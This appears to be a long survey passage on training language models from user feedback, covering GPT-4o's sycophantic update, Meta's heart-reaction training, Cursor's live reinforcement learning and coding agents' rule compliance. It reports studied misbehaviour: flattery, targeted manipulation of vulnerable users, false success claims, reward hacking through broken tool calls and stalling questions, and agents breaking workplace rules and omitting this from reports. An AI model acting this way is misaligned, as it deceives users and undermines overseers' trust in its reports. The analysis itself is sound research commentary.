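The same team then used the real feedback in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). They estimate that about 30% of participants held hostile conversations or sent toxic messages. A small trial before the launch attracted far fewer hostile users than the public site did after news coverage. Paid workers rated 83% of the bot's messages as good but only 66% of the users', and a smaller version of the bot got worse when it learned to imitate the users.

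Even in hostile conversations, much of the feedback seemed sincere. But users and paid workers often disagreed. The workers gave a good rating to 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users matched the workers' judgements 80.7% of the time. This rose to 82.0% when the researchers removed users whose ratings were often suspicious. A model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the workers, though, because it counted any real difference in taste as an error by the users.

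Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained on both sources to label the bot's old replies as good or bad, then trained the bot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad. After three rounds, workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%. The share of replies that users liked rose from 2.12% to 3.47%.

The researchers had to teach the bot safety separately. In tests on the smaller version, training on predicted ratings did not make replies safer in the most hostile conversations, where 64.2% were safe before the training and 59.8% after. The researchers then taught the bot to answer unsafe messages with a fixed request to change the subject. The share of safe replies rose to 99.4%, but the bot used the line far too often, and the share of replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. When the researchers varied the wording and also trained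 the bot to avoid the line in harmless conversations, the share rated as good returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies were safe.

### GPT-4o: when sincere approval misleads

Filtering out trolls doesn't help when sincere users reward the wrong answers. OpenAI thinks such rewards probably contributed to its best-known failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

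According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o learned from several reward signals at once, including whether an answer was correct, safe and to the user's liking. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

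A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 2 points more on users' ratings. If the primary signal supplies 80% of the reward and ratings supply 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the shares become 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training begins to favour it. The ratings still count for less than half of the reward. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

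OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the release, and most of the results were good. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements rather than the testers' impressions, and released the update.

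The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just been trained to get. If people reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it again in the test. Bai and colleagues checked for over-optimisation with a second reward model trained on separate data, but even that would have missed a preference for flattery shared by the people who provided the two sets of data.

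OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong with the model's behaviour. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, to reduce the worst of it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which it could do because it still had the old weights. The restoration took about 24 hours.

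In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its later account describes changes to the release process. OpenAI would treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would also test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. These changes address OpenAI's mistake of trusting good measurements over testers' doubts. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a form of approval, and someone can be satisfied for months with advice that harms them.

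OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the new signal, so its accounts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### How far to optimise for a heart

Meta ran an experiment of that kind on its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted user approval. The signal of approval was the Love reaction, a heart that users add to only about one message in a thousand.

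The researchers chose the heart partly because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in a person's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They then trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real users' heart reactions.

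All three new versions were also trained to be helpful (with a weight of 0.7) and safe (0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

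The 28% increase in Love reactions amounts to about 280 extra reactions per million messages. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, so its true gain could be very small. The version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both trained versions scored lower on safety than the baseline, although Han and colleagues write that the method maintained helpfulness and safety.

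The model learned to say goodbye too early, which was a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye in response to a series of meaningless messages. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model had predicted reactions very well for earlier versions, but none of those had been trained to score highly on it.

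Love reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a love reaction after being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

Meta's later work on chatbots with invented personalities gives users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes. It found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. In the end it used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help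 select training examples. Users still had an important role, because the team judged each version by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use in week-long A/B tests.

### Learning whom to deceive

An average can hide what happens to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat such a group differently. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model learned from ratings of its own latest answers, using a method that needs only separate good and bad examples, not paired ones.

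In one setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if it agreed. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. When the researchers had only 2% of users respond this way and the rest prefer sound advice, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else.

The reward favours a model that can tell vulnerable users from the rest. Suppose 98% of users give 1 point for sound advice and 0 for encouragement, while the other 2%, the vulnerable users, do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 on average, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the answer it likes earns 1. The gain over sound advice for everyone is small, but it comes entirely from encouraging the vulnerable users. The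 model could identify them from personal details in the conversation. Paid annotators usually reveal much less about themselves, which makes it harder for a model to exploit their individual weaknesses.

A booking assistant learned to tell simulated customers that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. It learned this because the customers could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when it reported the error. They were misled because they lacked the information to judge the answer, not because they were especially gullible.

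Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This was harder for the filter to detect.

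Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The extra safety examples improved the model's scores on these tests but did not make the therapy chatbot much less harmful. The model's written reasoning gave no better warning, because it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of people reward harmful answers, and that experimenting on real people in these settings could be unethical. They acknowledge that one of their settings, in which people have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product, where developers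 would combine users' ratings with other rewards.

### 127 simulated lives

A model could also learn from a single user, on that person's own phone or laptop. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with very small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. This training changed only a small set of weights added to the original model. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", most for 14 days and some for as long as a year.

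Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a user asks for. The first experiment compared five arrangements, with up to five lives each. The models began with a score of about 13 out of 100.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
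| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first. Those that ignored the user's words averaged 55 on day 7 but lost about half of that in the following week. Five lives that used both self-judgement and the user's words continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5, while a life trained on the true outcome ended at 61. Part of the gap may come from differences in training, because models trained with any judge other than the true outcome could also retry failed attempts and learn from the comparison.

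Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a second small model that receives the user's reaction but not the result. Its weights stay frozen, so the learning model can't influence how it judges. The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. The second version was used with more realistic users, who might be vague, leave without comment, or thank the assistant politely and give up.

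In three of the five lives with this second version, scores fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied warmly, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score, and the model trained on the failed attempt. Each of the three lives had learned from one to three such failures on the first night.

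A few bad lessons could do so much damage partly because the skill the models had learned was simple. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they made a purchase 99% of the time, though they chose products no better than before. When a model collapsed, it mostly stopped buying. A more complex skill might fail more gradually.

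The third version of Kongsilp's judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, then whether that verdict is good or bad. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five lives with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that models reached with true outcomes. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp did not test whether this caused the decline.

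Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Kongsilp points out that part of this relationship is circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures for the judge to accept. Without the lives trained on true outcomes, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

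The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives that used one of the separate judges, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a test in which the model serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Success depends on changes to a database that the customers never see. Kongsilp's third judge usually read the customers' reactions correctly, but customers often thanked the model sincerely after it had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and thanked the model although it had not completed the task. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted as lessons were failures of this kind. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by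 the three larger models that learned from the accepted conversations fell from 23% to 4%.

Interpreting politeness better can't solve this, because the customers don't know that anything went wrong. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to exploit the same gap in users' knowledge. But user feedback was not the only problem. Scores also fell for larger models trained on true outcomes, from 23% to 13%, although these models improved on airline tasks, which supplied about three quarters of their lessons. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

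All the users in these 127 lives were programs. Kongsilp gave the WebShop user access to whether each purchase was right, and decided how often it would be polite, vague or silent. The instructions used to train the third judge included an example almost identical to the polite message about the loafers, so the judge's success with that user is not an independent test. Tests with simulated users can show that a learning method fails when people behave in a certain way, but they can't show how many real people behave that way, or whether months of flattery would change what a real person wants. Simulated users also don't get bored or stop giving feedback once satisfied, as Cobot's users did, unless someone programs them to.

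Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as what they say. Someone who gives up but thanks the model warmly then counts as a customer who did not buy. A returned item or a cancelled booking could also reveal a mistake that the customer did not notice at the time, though perhaps only after the model has trained on it.

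## Learning from what users keep: the Cursor code editor

Programmers accept an AI system's suggestion, delete it, rewrite it or ask for another try. They do this to get their own program working, not to train a model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor of the same name, has used these reactions as implicit feedback for two models. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. The performance figures for both models come from Cursor.

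### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It's often impossible to tell from the code what the user will do next, and wrong guesses are distracting, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival, used a separate filter for this. A small model gave each situation a score based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and the software skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%.

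Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained Tab itself to stay silent. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. It is +0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. The model doesn't need to be given p, because it only has to learn which choice gets more reward.

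The threshold depends on how annoying Cursor decides a bad suggestion is. With these rewards, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. If the rewards were +0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, Tab would need a 50% chance of acceptance before making a suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

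### Retraining Tab every two hours

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The model tries different actions, and training makes each one more or less likely according to the reward that followed. If J is the average reward, the direction in which to change the model's weights θ is

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability the model gives that action, and E is the average over many requests. COACH's update has the same form, but a trainer chose its feedback, whereas Cursor's software works out the feedback from a keypress.

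Suppose Tab makes a suggestion in half of 100 similar situations, and users accept 10% of what they see. The five acceptances add 0.75 each and the 45 rejections subtract 0.25 each, for a total of −7.5, so training makes suggestions rarer in such situations. If users accepted 40%, the total would be +7.5 and suggestions would become more common. The 50 situations without a suggestion add nothing. If the model never made a suggestion in some situation, training could not teach it that users wanted one there, so the method needs some randomness.

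The formula averages over actions by the current model. After an update, Cursor's existing records cover people's reactions to the old model's suggestions, some of which the new model would no longer make. To get on-policy data, Cursor has to give the new version to users and watch what they do with it. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described the system.

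The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Tab mostly learned to interrupt people less, which was the purpose of the reward. The accept rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was good, because people can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

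### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and changes code in several places, so its users judge more than a single suggestion. Most of its training takes place in simulation. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company further trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, on code and then gave it programming tasks in copies of the Cursor environment.

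A computer is easier to simulate than the person using it, but the simulation also has to be convincing. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation.

Cursor therefore adds a round of training on real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle as it stood in March 2026:

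1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records what they do with its output.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
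5. If no result is significantly worse, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so users can get four or five versions in a day. Each version is tested before people use it and stays fixed while they do, which makes Composer less risky than the imaginary CodeBot, whose weights changed with every correction. The speed also keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Even so, Jackson and colleagues found the rewards noisy and needed large batches to make progress. They expect older data would also make over-optimisation more likely.

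CursorBench is harder than most public tests. Its median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used benchmarks, and its instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor also tests whether a model edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it handles interruptions. But five hours leaves little time for people to try a version and report that something feels off, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. The tests could also miss small losses. If each version were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, a single comparison probably wouldn't show it, but the losses would add up to more than 3 points in a week. Comparing each version with a much older one would catch this, but Jackson and colleagues mention comparisons only with the previous one.

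In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, live training had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved. Cursor gives no starting levels, number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much the changes matter. The first two measures are also close to what the model was trained to improve, since part of its reward came from its edits. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. The waiting time is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on users' reactions.

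### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Tab gets a reward of 0 when it shows no suggestion because Cursor wants it to be able to withhold suggestions. In Composer's training, two other actions also avoided penalties, which Cursor had not intended.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model wrote a call that the software couldn't carry out. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a broken call is worth 0. Broken calls can become more likely without being rewarded, because probability shifts to them as training makes the other actions on hard tasks less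 likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The second hack was subtler because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often useful when a request is ambiguous. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits, and it wasn't punished for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, however rarely the model edited, and without a correction the editing rate would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, and a stable rate doesn't prove that Composer now asks its questions at the right moments. Checking that would require looking at whether the requests were really unclear.

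### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from recording a click to calculating a reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and are less likely to accept cheating. Each attempted hack then helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

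Their two cases only partly support this. Cursor found the second hack by tracking the editing rate, not through users' complaints, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how it found the first. Users would probably have objected to both eventually, because an agent that keeps failing or asking questions is an obvious nuisance. The argument holds for harms that users notice and react to in a way the software records.

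Many faults in code don't meet those conditions. For example, a program that crashes might have two possible repairs. One changes a single line to hide the error, and users keep it 95% of the time. The other changes five files to remove the cause, and users keep it 85% of the time because they are wary of large changes. A reward for kept edits favours hiding the error, even if this corrupts the user's records a month later. In March 2026, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it would have learned from the apparent success long before then. If the fault is a security hole, it may harm customers who have never used Cursor.

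Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. That is true, but the dispute is over whether the reward captures what users want.

Cursor's signal is still better than thumbs-up ratings for a chat assistant, which can teach the assistant to flatter. Code has to run, tests and colleagues can expose mistakes, and the programmer often has to keep working with the result. Cursor also expects agents to take on longer jobs, so users would judge finished work instead of single edits. This feedback would be less frequent but clearer. It might reveal the bad repair if the user tests the finished program, but not if the damage takes a month to appear.

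Cheating in simulation is also easier to detect than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both tricks without user complaints, by using AI agents to monitor the training.

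### Learning the code that people leave behind

After rejecting a suggestion, a user often types the code they wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this code as training data for CodeBuddy, a coding product from Tencent Cloud.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. The user may accept the suggestion, change it or write something else. Once they move to another file or alter the surrounding code, Echo saves whatever now fills the gap between the two recorded parts. This is usually more than the user needed at the time, so a second language model cuts it down to a piece that someone could check in seconds. A further check removes broken code, passwords and personal information. CodeBuddy's model then learns to produce the remaining text by the same supervised method that InstructGPT used for its example answers.

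These records are demonstrations that people give without meaning to. As in DAgger, they show the right action in situations where the learner was already at work. Some of the examples have an empty gap, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty gap for every ten filled ones worked best. A larger share made the model suggest too little, and Dong and colleagues found that larger datasets needed an even smaller share. Suggesting nothing is so easy to learn that it can displace harder lessons, much as asking questions did for Composer.

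By Tencent's own figures, users inside Tencent Cloud went from accepting 25.7% of suggestions to accepting 35.7% over five months of improvements to Echo. Among external users, the rate was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the Echo model, so the improvement was not limited to Tencent's own programmers. Inside the company, acceptance grew by 39%, but the share of all code that came from the model grew by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so Echo's suggestions had probably become fewer or shorter, as Tab's became fewer. Dong and colleagues compared Echo with a model trained on conventional data, but not with reward-based training on the same users' reactions, so their results don't show which method makes better use of those reactions.

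The final code is not always the best code. Dong and colleagues point out that it may be a quick hack that the developer meant to replace. It also includes any suggestion that the user accepted without much thought, and the next model may learn that suggestion as if a person had written it.

### After March 2026

Cursor's later announcements put less emphasis on rapid live updates. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, learned from 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and from short written hints inserted at the point of an error. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) describes an outer loop in which A/B tests and users' ratings and comments help Cursor decide which weaknesses to test for and which harder tasks to create. An inner loop then trains the model on those tasks. A misleading reaction from a user therefore affects the model's weights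 only if an engineer acts on it. Neither the talk nor the Composer 2.5 announcement gives new results for the five-hour cycle.

Cursor has also used its data to train a more general model. *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit for legal and financial work as well as programming. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor showing how developers work with code and with agents. It also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, from which many CursorBench tasks are drawn. Cursor left CursorBench out of the published comparison and promised to remove the copy from future training. A similar leak into Composer's training data would weaken CursorBench as one of the checks that each new version, produced every five hours, has to pass.

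Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that runs its agents. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a product in which several agents work in parallel and checking their work is becoming the main bottleneck. That would also weaken the training signal, because if people can't review everything their agents write, an edit may stay in the code only because nobody has looked at it.

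### Whose work becomes training data

Users can keep their data out of training by turning on Privacy Mode, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When the mode is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions and use them to train models. Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* adds that the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off.

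Agreeing to share data with an editor's maker is not obviously the same as agreeing to help train a general model for a larger company. Live training also requires people to work with versions that nobody has used before, because it needs on-policy data. New services make the terms harder to follow. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported that Cursor had switched on a code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern that engineers raised in the weeks before SpaceX launched an AI agent called Grok Bot in August. The investigation alone doesn't show that confidential data reached SpaceX.

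Consent also affects what the model learns. Companies with strict rules about their code are the most likely to keep Privacy Mode on, so the people who teach Composer probably work more often alone or on less sensitive projects. An edit that satisfies them may not suit a bank with a twenty-year-old codebase. Corrections from the bank's programmers would show the difference, but Cursor has promised not to use their data.

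## Teaching in words: instructions, corrections and memory

When an agent rewrites a failing test to make it pass, a programmer can undo the edit, but undoing it doesn't show the agent what was wrong. To explain the mistake, the programmer can write "never change the test files." The effect of that instruction depends on whether it stays in the current conversation, is saved in an instruction file or a stored memory, or is used to change the model's weights.

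### Teaching a robot by talking to it

Researchers in interactive task learning study agents that learn new tasks from a person's explicit instruction, usually a mixture of talk, pointing and demonstration. Suppose the kitchen robot can pick up, carry, put down and wipe, and its owner tells it to clear the table. It doesn't know that task, so it asks what to do. The owner answers, "Put the mugs on the rack, then wipe the table." The robot sees two racks, so it asks which one. It then stores "clear the table" as a task with two parts, and the owner can later use the phrase as one step of a longer task.

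Thomaz and colleagues also include the state of the conversation, such as whose turn it is to act, in the common ground between teacher and learner. Timing matters too, since a late "mm-hm" can mean something different from a prompt one. One of their examples is a care robot that learns to lift a person from a bed or a chair while the person calls out "slower" or "careful". The robot has to interpret what "slower" means for a lift, but it doesn't need to speak.

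*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) describes a way to make spoken corrections last. Its robots had two policies. One generated a short verbal instruction based on the scene, and the other turned that instruction into arm movements. When a person said "move a bit to the left", the sentence replaced the first policy's instruction, and the arm moved left at once. The researchers later trained the first policy on these corrections so that it would generate the same instruction in similar situations. The robots improved at long jobs such as packing a bag, without any new demonstrations by remote control. The method works only for movements that the second policy can already produce in response to an instruction.

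### A rule in the conversation

Current coding agents understand "never change the test files" without special training. When a user types this rule into a conversation, it takes effect at once but normally applies only to that session, and its effect can weaken before the session ends.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) measures this fading. In one test, the model Mistral Large 3 helped debug a computer system under several standing rules. It always followed the rule to include the incident number in its replies, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, although nobody was trying to trick it. "Never change the test files" is also a ban, and a programmer who sees the agent still following a more visible rule may wrongly assume that it is following this one too.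 Asking the agent to list every test file it changed might help, because that turns part of the ban into something it has to produce.

Long sessions can also cause an agent to lose a user's instructions. When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of side constraints, the requirements that users mention alongside their main request. A constraint was more likely to survive if the user repeated it, put it near the end or worded it directly and strictly. The paper proposes using a small language model to read the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints. This keeps many more of them in the agent's context, but the agent may still disobey them.

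### A rule in a file

Programmers can avoid retyping a rule by putting it in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. The rule lasts until someone deletes it, and it applies to everyone whose agent works on the project. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file.

These files don't seem to make agents much more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from smaller ones. Files written by AI lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers, which only the second set had, raised success by 2.4%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant.

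*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs by two agents, with and without a context file. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study was so small that it could have missed even a large effect. But in the near misses, Khatri found that the agents had mostly failed through poor engineering, not because they lacked a fact the file could have supplied.

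The files did change how the agents worked. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. In a comparison covering only five tasks, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the warning instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. Some rules, such as "never change the test files", are meant only to change how an agent works. Obeying that rule could even lower the share of tasks that an agent appears to finish, because it rules out an easy way to cheat.

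Compliance is the better measure here, and the results vary widely. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports weaker compliance in everyday use. The study used programs to check whether 6,541 changes that agents had made to 268 public projects followed the projects' instructions. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, though agents followed some instructions every time and others never.

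Agents seem especially bad at following rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI. Some rules added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had done the work, and the agents followed these some of the time. Other rules required the agent to refuse the job or hand it to a person, and no agent followed these unprompted. One reason is that the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the researchers quoted the ban on AI contributions word for word, three of the four agents never refused, and the fourth refused at most 10% of the time. Agents may obey a ban on editing tests more often, because it requires them only to leave one folder alone, not to refuse a whole job.

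A ban can also conflict with the user's request. If a user asks an agent to get every test passing and then leaves for the day, editing a test may be the quickest way to finish. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) recreates this kind of conflict in simulated workplaces. To finish each task, the agent had to override someone else's authority, for example by going ahead without an approver's sign-off. The user had left, and the software told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. The 12 tested models broke a rule more often when it appeared in a workplace document than when the user stated it. They had almost always seen the rule before breaking it, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had also written it down first. The agent often left the violation out of its final report.

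The opposite failure is to apply a rule too widely. If the programmer later asks for a feature that changes what the program should do, some old tests will describe the wrong behaviour. An agent that still obeys the rule will leave them failing or build the feature around them. The programmer probably meant "don't change a test to hide a bug", but the file contains only a shorter version. Writing down the reason would help both the agent and whoever has to decide a year later whether the rule still applies.

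Developers can enforce some rules with software. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that compliance with a simple instruction tended to fall as an agent wrote more code in a session, while the length of the configuration file and contradictions between files had no measurable effect. It recommends small programs that repeat the rule during the session, and automatic checks on the finished code. A check that rejects any change to the test folder works even if the agent forgets the rule, but it blocks necessary changes as well as dishonest ones.

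### Memories that the system keeps for itself

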